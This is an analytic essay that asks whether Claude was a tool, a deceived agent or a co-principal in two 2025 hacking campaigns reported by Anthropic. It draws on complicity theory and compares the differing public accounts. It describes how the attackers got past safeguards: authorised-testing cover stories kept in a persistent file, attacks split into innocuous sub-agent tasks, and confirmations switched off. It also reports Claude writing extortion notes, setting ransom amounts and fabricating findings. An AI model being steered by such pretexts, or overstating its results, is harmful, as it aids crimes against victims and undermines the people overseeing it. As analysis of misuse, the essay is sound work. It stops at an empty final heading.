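# Was Claude a Tool, a Deceived Agent or a Co-Principal in the 2025 Cyberattacks?

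## What it means to be a co-principal in a wrong

In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its AI model, Claude, for most of the hands-on work in two hacking campaigns. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers the first, a criminal's extortion scheme. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers the second, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In both, the attackers told Claude that the work was authorised security testing, which raises the question of whether Claude was a tool, a deceived agent or a co-principal in these wrongs.

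Lawyers and philosophers developed the terms for this sort of question with human beings in mind. A *principal* is someone who commits a wrong as its author, and an *accomplice* is someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong whose author is another. In an example from *Group Criminality*, a chapter of an online criminal law casebook, Huey knows that Louie is about to rob a bank and offers him a gun, and Louie takes it and robs the bank. Louie is the principal and Huey is the accomplice. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court applied the word "principal" to the actual perpetrator "even if his role may be subordinate to that of others". *Co-principals* are two or more people who commit the same wrong as its authors, carrying it out together under a shared plan. Cecil and Mehigan (2020), in *A Practical Guide to Secondary Liability and Joint Enterprise Post-Jogee*, call them joint principals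 and give the example of two people who walk into a corner shop intending to threaten the sales assistant and are both guilty of the robbery.

An *innocent agent* is someone whom a wrongdoer uses to carry out a wrong, but who is not guilty of it herself. Public Defenders NSW's *Principles of Complicity*, a legal reference from New South Wales, gives two reasons why an agent may be innocent. She may lack the guilty state of mind that the offence requires, or she may not be criminally responsible at all, for instance because of her age or insanity. A *deceived agent* is an innocent agent who lacks the guilty state of mind because somebody told her something false.

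A *tool* is further still from being a co-principal. A person acts through it, and it is not a party to the act. Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, imagines Peter programming a drone to take Violet's wallet. Peter commits theft even though he never touches the wallet. He would also be the thief if he sent a gullible friend to fetch "his" wallet from Violet's bag, so his guilt hardly depends on which he uses. The difference affects what we say about the friend. Unlike the drone, she has a belief about the errand. The belief is false, but if it were true, she would be doing Peter an ordinary favour.

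In the law of agency, and in the writing of AI developers, a "principal" is the party on whose behalf an agent acts, such as a lawyer's client or the person whose instructions an AI system is meant to follow. Being a principal in this sense has nothing to do with guilt. A thief who hires a driver is the driver's principal in this sense and, separately, a principal in the theft. Nobody doubts that the attackers gave Claude its instructions. People who ask whether Claude was a co-principal are asking whether it was one of the wrongdoers.

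### Lepora and Goodin's scheme

In English law, an accessory is guilty of the same offence as the principal, as the UK Supreme Court restated in *Jogee*. Judging how much of a wrong belongs to each party therefore requires finer distinctions than "principal" and "accomplice". Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin draw such distinctions in their work on humanitarian aid among people who commit atrocities.

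Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, use "principal" and "co-principal" only for agents whose actions *constitute* the wrong. A "contributory agent" helps to cause the wrong by doing something that is not itself part of it. Roughly, co-principals share a plan and complicit agents knowingly help with someone else's, but the distinction depends first on what the agent does. Their main case is the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994 to 1996, where the defeated army and its militias used civilians as a human shield. The militia leaders were co-principals because the shielding was their act. The government of Zaire helped them a great deal by letting them cross the border with heavy weapons, but it did not itself use civilians as a shield, so it was a collaborator, which Lepora and Goodin treat as a form of complicity.

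The plan comes in at the next step. Lepora and Goodin separate plan-makers, who share in formulating the scheme, from plan-takers, who follow a scheme that others laid down. The forms of co-principalship differ on this point:

- In *full joint wrongdoing* everyone makes the plan and everyone does the same thing.
- In *co-operation* the parties take the plan as their own and play different parts in it, and some of them may have had no hand in designing it.
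- In *conspiracy* what they share is the making of the plan.
- *Collusion* is planning in secret.

A co-principal can therefore be a pure plan-taker. On this account, radio journalists who spread the militias' propaganda were co-principals of this kind, because they approved of the plan and fitted their broadcasts to it. Co-principals can also want different things from the same wrong, although sharing a plan makes a shared purpose more likely.

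The forms of complicity are more varied. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, lists collaboration (going along with the wrongdoer's plan), connivance, condoning, consorting and contiguity where these make a causal difference, and "complicity simpliciter" for whatever is left. A person can have different roles in different wrongs, so someone who helps to plan a heist and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a complicit contributor to the robbery.

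Each co-principal answers for the whole of the wrong, much as each partner in a firm is liable for all of its debts, in a comparison that Lepora and Goodin draw in their opening chapter. Complicity has a lower threshold and comes in degrees. According to Lepora and Goodin, three things suffice for it:

1. The agent makes a contribution that is neither involuntary nor accidental.
2. She knows that she is contributing, or is culpably ignorant of it.
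3. She knows that what she contributes to is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of that.

Someone who contributes to a wrong need not want it to succeed. She contributes from the outside, like someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door without joining the troop. Contributors also include the "culpably ignorant", who did not know but should have.

Blame then follows a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives as

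CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame due for complicity, BF the badness of the principal's wrong, CF the size of the contribution and SP the extent to which the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. RF is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew of her contribution and knew that the act was wrong. Nobody could credibly assign numbers to most of these, but the formula is useful for showing which factors can cancel others. RF multiplies both terms, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, however indispensable she was, because she didn't act voluntarily and her RF is zero. If only SP is zero, the first term remains, so someone can be to blame for helping with a crime even if she has no interest in it.

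CF has several parts, of which *centrality* is the best defined. Centrality is the share of the ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. If a burglar would have got in by some other route in seven cases out of ten, the man who lent him a ladder has a centrality of 0.3.

Other writers draw the boundaries elsewhere, as Goodin and Lepora once did themselves. Their earlier article, *Grading Complicity in Rwandan Refugee Camps*, still counted co-operation and collusion as kinds of complicity. The *Jogee* judgment treats the man who keeps guard outside the bank as an accessory, whereas the book classes the lookout and the getaway driver as co-operating co-principals, so its moral category is wider than the legal one. *Complicity and causality*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner, argues that nobody participates in another's wrong without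 making a causal difference to it, so principals and accessories must be distinguished by the kind of difference they make. These disputes matter little for someone who carries out the deed with his own hands, since all of these accounts put him in the principal's position and the remaining question is whether he was innocent in it.

### The locksmith

Suppose a man asks a locksmith to open a safe. He says that it is his and that he has lost the combination, but it belongs to somebody else. Here are three ways the job might go.

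**Version A.** The locksmith believes the client and opens the safe. Opening it is part of the theft itself, not just a contribution to it. He is still not a co-principal, because the plan he is carrying out, as he understands it, is for an owner to recover his own papers. He is a deceived agent, and his only defence is ignorance. That defence does not fully excuse him if the client met him at midnight in a stranger's office and could not say what was in the safe, because he ought then to have asked questions.

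In Version B, the client tells the same story, the locksmith opens the safe, and the client then asks him to draft a ransom demand for the contents. The request does not fit the story, since nobody demands a ransom for his own papers. If the locksmith writes the letter anyway, he either knows what he is helping with or should know. He may answer that the client said the letter was for a drill, to see how the staff would react. Much then depends on whether a competent locksmith would have believed that.

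On Lepora and Goodin's terms, he is complicit in the extortion but remains innocent in opening the safe, because he did not know then what he learned afterwards. If he opens a second safe for the same client, he no longer has that excuse. He is not yet a co-principal in the extortion if he only words a letter for the client to send. He would become one if he worked out how much the victim could afford and set the deadline, because he would then be making part of the plan.

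In version C, the locksmith knows that the job is a theft, agrees to it and picks the method. He is a co-principal, and his knowledge matters more to that than his choice of method. If he knowingly joined the theft but worked the dial exactly as the client dictated, he would be a plan-taker, but still a co-operator. If he didn't know about the theft, he would be back in version A, where he also picked his own method but was completely innocent. Once he knows, picking the method shows how involved he is, because he has moved from following the plan to making some of it.

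In C, unlike B, the locksmith has taken up the plan as his own. How much this takes is disputed, and the philosopher Michael Bratman's conditions for shared intention are more demanding than Lepora and Goodin's. Lepora and Goodin do describe a difference that an outsider could look for. People who merely *accept* a plan do exactly what it stipulates, and may go on doing so when they can see that it no longer serves its purpose. People who *adopt* one try to make it work, keep track of what their partners are doing and adjust. A locksmith who finds a second lock behind the first and starts on it unasked looks like he has adopted the plan. But an honest locksmith, working for a man he takes to be the owner, would do the same. Initiative is therefore evidence that an agent is committed to some plan, but one has to know what the agent believed to tell which plan it is.

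The scheme also has a gap, because its clause on culpable ignorance is written for contributors. A locksmith who opens the safe himself, when he should have seen through the story, does more than contribute, but he cannot have adopted a plan he failed to notice. He is probably negligent, which places him somewhere between the innocent agent and the co-principal.

### Claude Code, instances and context

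Both campaigns ran on Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as an "agentic coding tool". A user types a request in ordinary language, and the model can then read and write files, run commands on a computer, look at the results and decide what to do next. It repeats this until the job is done. An AI system is *agentic* if it pursues a goal over many steps in this way.

The underlying model is a fixed set of learned numbers, and many copies of it run at the same time. Each running copy is an *instance*. Its *context* is the text it has to work from: the user's instructions, the files it has read and the results of its own earlier steps. An instance has only its training and this context, so it has no access to what another instance has seen unless a person or a program passes the text along. Users can also keep standing instructions in a file that Claude Code loads each time. The extortionist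 put his cover story in such a file, which Anthropic says supplied "persistent context for every interaction".

For a large job, one instance can serve as an *orchestrator*, which splits the work into tasks, gives each to another instance, called a *sub-agent*, and collects the results. A sub-agent's context may contain little besides its own task, so it may not know about the others. Anthropic reports that each task in the espionage campaign "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the reverse arrangement, in which an AI agent breaks a crime into harmless-looking errands and hires people to run them. There, whether a hired person is an innocent agent depends on intent, and someone who coordinates a crime may be its principal even if the person who performs it doesn't know what it is.

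"Claude knew" and "Claude did not know" are therefore incomplete without specifying which instance and what was in its context. Anthropic's account leaves some doubt about the most important instance. In one passage, Anthropic says that Claude itself broke the attacks down into tasks. In the next paragraph, it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose orchestration logic kept track of the attack. If the first description is right, some instance of Claude had the list of tasks in its context, but if the second is right, perhaps only the attackers' own software had that list.

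People can describe Claude's part in three ways. They can call it a tool, like Peter's drone, in which case it makes no sense to ask what it believed about the task. They can call it a deceived agent, like the locksmith in version A, who acts because of a lie. Or they can call it a co-principal, like the locksmith in version C. "Accomplice" doesn't fit the break-ins well, because Claude's instances carried them out directly, but it fits the drafting of a ransom note better.

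## The extortion campaign: what the criminal and Claude each decided

The extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The campaign involved copying victims' files and threatening to publish them, whereas in an ordinary ransomware attack the criminal locks the files and sells back the key. The files included patient records, bank details, social security numbers and, from a defence contractor, documents under US export controls. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says elsewhere in its report that some exceeded $500,000.

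Anthropic calls the operation GTG-2002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for actors who abuse AI (Anthropic, 2026). According to Gizmodo, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the US. Gizmodo adds that it is unclear how many victims paid. The dates don't quite agree. Gizmodo reports that the operation lasted over three months, The Hacker News places it in July 2025, and Anthropic later dated its own findings to June. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and began work on an automated screening tool for this kind of activity.

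### Who decided what

The criminal made many of his decisions at the start, in a standing instruction file that set out his preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic calls the methods "simply a preferential guide" and says that Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions". In a company video, partially transcribed in a dataset on Hugging Face, Klein and Alex Moix, an investigator on his team, said the criminal also encouraged Claude to use whatever else it knew and to keep trying until it succeeded. They said Claude then worked as if it were at the keyboard, and the criminal would "gently nudge" it.

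One of the victims was a church, whose network was breached through an attack on its VPN, the gateway staff use to reach the internal network from outside. Claude looked for the machines of administrators and finance staff and collected what was on them, including information about donors. The criminal, having decided to extort the church, then asked Claude to analyse the data and develop a scheme. Claude proposed threatening to reveal who the donors were and how much they gave, which might harm the parishioners enough that the church would pay.

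The table divides the decisions in the whole campaign between the criminal and Claude. It counts a decision as Claude's if the criminal's instructions left it open and the model's output determined it. The table does not address whether a model can decide anything in a fuller sense.

| Decision | The criminal | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Chose to make money by extortion | No reported part |
| Targets | Supplied a scheme for ranking targets and went after organisations with a certain type of VPN | Scanned thousands of VPN endpoints for weak ones |
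| Way in | Listed his preferred methods | Worked out how best to get into each network |
| Data to take | Made general requests, which appear only in simulated examples | Chose which data to copy |
| Ransom amount | May have approved the figures | Worked out amounts from the victims' finances |
| Wording of the threat | Asked for an extortion scheme | Wrote notes tailored to each victim |
| Way of making money | Presumably made the final choice | Drew up the options |

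Anthropic's examples of Claude's "strategic" decisions are how to penetrate networks, which data to take and how to frame the demands. "Strategic" is a strong word for these decisions, because they are all choices of means. The criminal had already decided to extort money from victims. Anthropic used more careful wording in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the report, where Claude "was allowed to make" these decisions. This is more careful because a person who allows a decision can usually reverse it.

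Claude's share was largest in the ransom work. It analysed the stolen financial data to set an appropriate demand and wrote ransom notes that cited exact financial figures, employee counts and the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that increased over time. The locksmith, too, would have become part-author of the extortion by pricing the ransom and setting the deadline. Field (2025), in *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, an article for The Verge, says the criminals estimated what the data would fetch on the dark web. But Field's source is Anthropic, and in the Hugging Face transcript the investigators say Claude made that estimate and suggested how much to ask for.

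A suggested price becomes a demand only when somebody accepts the figure and sends the note. Anthropic is vague about this step. In one passage Claude generates the notes that appear on the victims' machines, while in another "the actor" creates them. It would help to know whether the criminal read each note before it was sent, or ever changed the amount.

The "profit plans" raise the same problem. In these documents, Claude set out several ways to make money from the same stolen data: blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or extort the individuals whose details were in it. The example Anthropic published adds a fourth option that combines these, and ends by recommending that the criminal start with the organisation. Claude's recommendation left the choice to the criminal, and Anthropic does not report whether the criminal followed it, so the evidence does not show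 that Claude decided how to make money from the data.

Anthropic's account of the technical work has a similar gap. When security software caught the first attempts to hide the criminal's programs, Claude supplied new ways of hiding them. The account doesn't make clear whether Claude had adopted the criminal's plan or was only responding to a new request after each failure.

### The cover story and the criminal purpose

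According to the cover story in the instruction file, the criminal was testing network security under official support contracts. In the Hugging Face transcript, the investigators say this role-play got past both the model's training and Anthropic's further defences. Anthropic's report mentions no refusal by Claude in this campaign, although in the video the investigators say Claude refused many times when a different criminal was using it to write ransomware.

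Claude seems to have had a description of the crime as well as the cover story. Anthropic published an example of a session summary, which Claude Code writes during a long session so that it can continue from there. Under "Primary Request and Intent", the example lists breaking into corporate systems, making money from the access through digital currencies or the black market, and setting up anonymous channels for extortion. A note above it records that the user "sought financial gain through illicit means". Within a few lines, a second example gives the main focus as a "security assessment" of a government financial institution and the ultimate goal as demonstrating complete compromise "for extortion purposes".

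However, Anthropic labels these examples "simulated", which makes them weaker evidence than they look. In its announcement, Anthropic says its threat intelligence team created the profit plan and the ransom note "for research and demonstration purposes", the latter after analysing files from the real operation. The caption in the full report describes the same note as "generated by Claude after analyzing extracted files", perhaps referring to the original on which the team based its version. Either way, the wording cannot reliably be attributed to Claude, so the note's ending, "Do not test us. We came prepared", is not good evidence of Claude's attitude. The second example also doesn't show whether Claude's real summaries used the word "extortion".

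According to Anthropic, the instruction file was in Claude's context throughout, so the claim of authorised testing was still there when the criminal asked for an extortion scheme. This is evidence, beyond the simulations, that the cover story and the criminal purpose overlapped at the ransom stage.

The evidence that Claude knew the illicit purpose is weaker for the break-ins, because the purpose may have entered its context only afterwards. In the video, the request for an extortion scheme comes after Claude has finished collecting the data, so an instance breaking into the first victim's network may have had only the cover story. The simulated summary puts the illicit purpose next to the instruction to break in, but a reconstruction is a poor guide to the order of events.

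For later victims, what Claude had in its context depended on how the criminal ran the sessions. The investigators say that once Claude had finished with one organisation it would "roll on to the next target", and the simulated summary includes an instruction to do so. If the next break-in took place in the same session, or in a new one that started from a summary of the last, the instance responsible had the previous extortion in its context. If the criminal opened a clean session for each victim, the instance had the instruction file and little else. The real logs would show which of these happened, but Anthropic's report does not include them.

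### "End-to-end" or "in the loop"

Anthropic's later description of the campaign fits poorly with its first. When the August report came out, Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as Field reports. In November, Anthropic compared the campaign with the newly discovered espionage one and wrote that in the earlier case "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". Anthropic made the same comparison in its public summary.

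Each description suited the announcement it came with. In August the news was that an AI had carried out the hacking itself, and The Japan Times (2025) quoted Anthropic as calling the case "unprecedented". In November the news was a campaign with far less human involvement, and the extortion looked more human-led by comparison. That later ranking has lasted, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) singles out the espionage group for using Claude Code as an "autonomous operator". But in August Anthropic had already called Claude an "active operator" in the extortion campaign, and it has not withdrawn that description.

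Compared with other criminals, this one did hand a lot over to Claude. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. 80% of them had misused Claude Code, so using an agentic tool was common. Only 54 had used a model for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as Claude did in the extortion campaign.

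The two descriptions are compatible if Klein described who executed the operation and the November report described who directed it, because one party can do all the work while another regularly supervises it.

Most of the details fit this reading. The criminal wrote the guide, steered Claude while it worked, and asked for the extortion scheme once he had the data. Anthropic describes the break-ins using the terms "real-time assistance" and "guidance", which implies that Claude was assisting someone. The criminal could probably follow what Claude was doing, since Anthropic calls him sophisticated and he had supplied some of his own methods.

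He also had time to check the important decisions. Seventeen victims in a month is roughly one every two days, and reading a ransom note takes a few minutes. He probably saw much less of what happened inside each network. In the Hugging Face transcript, an investigator says that Claude Code could break in, find the data and remove it before a human defender would have time to review an alert. At that speed, the criminal could hardly have approved every step.

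The November report also gives the criminal a larger role in gaining access to victims' networks. According to Anthropic, he "began intrusions with compromised VPNs", whereas in the August version Claude's scanning found vulnerable systems. Both accounts may be true of different victims. The investigators say he targeted organisations whose VPN he might already have credentials for or thought he could force his way into.

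The criminal may not have supervised Claude closely. According to the notes on the first simulated summary, the user had "disabled confirmations". Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so if the real criminal turned that off, he did not approve each action. He still chose to work that way, and he could interrupt Claude whenever he liked.

The November description is therefore right about the campaign as a whole, but it gives little detail about the particular choices within it. Someone can be in the loop and still agree to every plan. Anthropic published an estimate of the human share of the work for the espionage campaign but not for this one, and it doesn't say how often the criminal stepped in or rejected a plan. On the evidence available, the criminal decided to extort the victims and Claude worked out most of how to do it. The criminal could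 veto Claude's plans but may never have done so.

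## The espionage campaign: what the operators and Claude each decided

Unlike the extortionist, the operators of the espionage campaign had Claude stop at fixed points and wait for one of them to approve the next step.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. The group behind it, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of intrusions. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath that most of the attempts failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic's report does not name the victims, but Guru and colleagues later wrote that they included government and critical infrastructure targets in several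 countries.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic gives some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and it chose targets that China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The hackers also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

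China's foreign ministry replied that Anthropic was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that such a group would use an American model, where it was likely to be caught, when it had its own private models. She suspected that the hackers wanted people to notice them. Some descriptions of the group are more cautious than Anthropic's first one. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, uses the phrase "likely China nexus", and in September 2026 Anthropic wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The group's identity matters little to the argument about Claude, because a false story can deceive an agent whichever government employs the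 person telling it.

### The six phases

Before the attacks began, the operators built a framework, software that passed tasks to Claude Code and connected it to ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases. The table assigns decisions by the same rule as the extortion campaign table.

| Phase | The operators | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Chose the target and supplied the cover story | Almost no part |
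| 2. Reconnaissance | Told Claude to explore the target's systems | Chose where to look and which systems were valuable |
| 3. Breaking in | Reviewed Claude's findings and approved the break-in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested the code to exploit them |
| 4. Moving through the network | Approved the use of stolen credentials (usernames and passwords) | Worked out which credentials opened which systems |
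| 5. Taking data | Approved the final scope of the theft | Searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value |
| 6. Records and handover | Apparently passed the access on to other teams | Wrote up the whole intrusion |

The operators therefore decided whom to attack and whether to continue, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the attacks. Anthropic says that Claude had the most autonomy in the fifth phase. At one technology company, it searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and ranked it. To do this, Claude needed some idea of what the operators wanted, but Anthropic does not explain whether they gave it a list or left it to guess. Guru and colleagues say that Claude made "real-time decisions about what to do and what data to collect", which suggests that any list was fairly loose.

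Anthropic's public summary estimates "perhaps 4-6" approval points in each hacking campaign. The full report describes three kinds: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to get further into the network, and the final decision on what data to take and keep. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude would list the assets it had found and wait for a human to review them before starting the next step.

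These approvals covered less than the list suggests. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude had already written and tested its code before an operator approved exploitation. The test involved checking for a response, so Claude had presumably acted on the target's systems by then.

Anthropic's account of the approval for stolen credentials is even vaguer. Anthropic first says that humans authorised using them to move through the network, but later says that humans reviewed them and authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems". The second version would leave Claude free to use most of what it had stolen.

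Anthropic's example of a database theft has the same problem. Before the operator approved which data to take, Claude had already created a hidden account for getting back in and downloaded its results to a "local system". Anthropic doesn't say whose system this was. If it was the victim's, the operator could still have stopped the theft, but if it was the attackers', the data was already gone and the operator was only deciding what to keep. The example also includes no approval for the hidden account, though the operators may have asked for the account in advance.

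Within these limits, the approvals seem to have been more than a formality. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by The Verge, Klein said that the human was involved at "a few critical chokepoints". His examples of what the human said there include both "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue". Klein may have been paraphrasing rather than quoting from logs, but this is some evidence that the operators occasionally said no. Anthropic has published no similar evidence about the extortionist.

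### What the figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures

According to Anthropic's report, Claude did about 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work" independently, and humans supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the "total effort". Tactical work is the hands-on part of an intrusion, such as scanning systems, breaking in and sorting data. Choosing the targets isn't tactical work, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure leaves out the operators' most important decision.

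Anthropic has also described the figure in ways that don't mean the same thing. In the public summary, it is a share of "the campaign", which should include choosing the targets. Graham told Congress it was a share of the work "that previously required humans to do". Hackers have long used software to scan networks, so a scan that Claude started might count as tactical work without being work that previously required a human. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the related complaint that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway.

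Anthropic inferred the share from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, rather than measuring it directly. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The public summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected on 14 November, the day after publication. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request, so it is good evidence that nobody was directing Claude step by step. But a simple script can also send several requests per second, so the rate shows that the work was automated without showing that Claude was making the decisions. It also can't be converted into a particular percentage.

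Anthropic also argues that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggests that Claude was itself analysing the stolen material rather than explaining it to someone else. This argument is better than the one from speed because it concerns what Claude was doing.

The full report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. In the break-in, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share is the operator's time divided by the total.

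| Example | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 2 ÷ (2 + 240) = 0.8% | 10 ÷ (10 + 60) = 14.3% |
| Database theft | 5 ÷ (5 + 360) = 1.4% | 20 ÷ (20 + 120) = 14.3% |

The extremes are unlikely, because they combine the quickest operator with the slowest run by Claude, or the reverse. If longer reviews went with longer runs, the human share was between 3 and 5 per cent in both examples. Measured by time, then, Claude probably did more than 80 to 90 per cent of the work in these two operations.

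Counting actions gives a different answer. Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator in the break-in, and nine by Claude and two by the operator in the theft. The operator therefore took about 13 per cent of the actions in the break-in and 18 per cent in the theft, which fits Anthropic's estimate. The match may well be a coincidence, since whoever wrote the examples could have split the actions into smaller steps.

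Both counts leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system and "human intensive". If it took one person 160 hours, to pick an illustrative figure, that would be a little over five hours for each of 30 targets. For a target where Claude carried out both of the example operations, and the operators and Claude took the average time, the human share would rise from about 5 per cent to about 46 per cent. Nobody outside the group knows the real number of hours. Anthropic says that it "only" has "visibility into Claude usage", so it couldn't see the operators writing software elsewhere, planning, or checking results by hand.

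The operators had a lot to check. Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic treats these as hallucinations, the confident errors that language models also make in ordinary use, and says that the attackers had to validate all of Claude's results carefully. That would be hard to do in a review of 2 to 10 minutes, unless the operators did much of the checking at another time or had Claude check again. Klein's examples of what an operator would say include "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

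CyberScoop concluded that Claude's work was subject to "constant human validation and review", whereas Anthropic describes the operators' direct engagement as "minimal". Klein's view, in the CyberScoop interview, was somewhere between the two. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but that it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Claude did most of the hands-on work, but the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate. How much moral weight that share carries is a separate question.

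### The cover story and the division into tasks

Anthropic gives two versions of the cover story about defensive security testing. According to its full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. According to the public summary, they told Claude that Claude worked for such a firm. They may have done both, since Anthropic also mentions "established personas". In either version, Claude had to rely on someone's claim that the target had agreed to the test.

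Anthropic says this was enough to get the campaign started, and that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. So Anthropic's monitoring, rather than an objection from Claude, seems to have exposed the campaign. The report does not mention Claude refusing any tasks, although Anthropic says the operators "had to convince" it, which may mean their first attempts failed.

The second part of the deception was to hide the overall attack from Claude. According to Anthropic, the operators presented tasks as routine technical requests, so that Claude carried out parts of an attack "without access to the broader malicious context". A sub-agent told to check which passwords on a list work would be given much the same task in an honest security test.

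But accounts differ on who divided the attack into these tasks. A passage in the full report says Claude did so as orchestrator, while the public summary says the attackers "broke down their attacks into small, seemingly innocent tasks". Of the later accounts, MITRE's entry says the operators divided up the work, whereas the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), in a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, wrote that the framework enabled Claude to do so.

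Both could be true, because the operators' software may have split the campaign into phases and an instance of Claude may then have divided each phase into smaller jobs. Anthropic's executive summary slightly supports this, saying that the human operator tasked instances of Claude Code to work in groups as "penetration testing orchestrators and agents". Penetration testing means breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to test their defences. If the quoted phrase reflects the operators' own instructions, the orchestrator had a wider view than its sub-agents but had also been given the cover story.

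Some instances, however, handled more than a fragment of the attack. Claude kept its operational context across sessions that lasted several days, and it wrote files that tracked the stolen credentials, the extracted data and the complete progress of the attack. Anthropic's claim about missing context is therefore most plausible for the sub-agents and much less plausible for an instance that divided the work or wrote it up. What such an instance could have inferred still depends on what else the operators had told it.

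### The sceptics

Within days of publication, several security researchers questioned Anthropic's account. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025), a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are traces such as the attackers' tools or the computers they attacked from, and other organisations use them to check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray pointed out that US agencies had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage operation. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher in the UK, said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that the report contained no actionable intelligence. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others, but did not want to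 make them public.

The missing indicators are a problem for defenders, but they matter less for deciding what part Claude played. An indicator can confirm that an attack came from a certain computer, but not whether a human or Claude chose the next step. The omissions Easterly lists are more relevant here: the prompts, the failures, how the chains of agents worked, and how often humans had to intervene.

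Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that Claude could have performed so well. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time when everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Murray also thought Anthropic was implying that the attackers had made Claude Code unusually reliable.

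The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the share of the work Claude did, not its success rate, as this objection assumes. Claude can do most of the work in a campaign and do much of it badly. Anthropic describes a system that invented results and failed against most of its targets, even with purpose-built software around it and humans checking its output, which is roughly what Tentler's experience would suggest. Even then, there was also outside evidence that models could do this kind of work. CyberScoop mentions a New York University team that used a version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, and the company XBOW, whose AI tool had topped the leaderboards for finding software flaws. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. It is still reasonable to doubt the exact percentage, but the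 claim that an AI model could carry out most of the steps no longer looks unusual.

Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have worked better. They might have, but that bears on how dangerous the campaign was, not on who carried it out.

Anthropic also had reasons to make the attack sound impressive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant, "Kostas T", who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" because it dwelt on what Anthropic's AI could do. Anthropic sells AI products, and its report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence. Graham used his testimony about the campaign to argue that the United States should keep its lead in AI chips.

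Anthropic also had a reason to stress the deception, which the sceptics mostly overlooked. A company whose product broke into government agencies would much rather say that the hackers tricked the product than that the product went along with them. Anthropic writes repeatedly that the attackers "manipulated" Claude, and Graham told Congress that they "deceived the model into believing the tasks were ethical cybersecurity tests". Graham's statement is an interpretation, because Anthropic could see from the logs what the operators told Claude and what Claude did next, but had to infer what Claude believed.

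### Later corroboration

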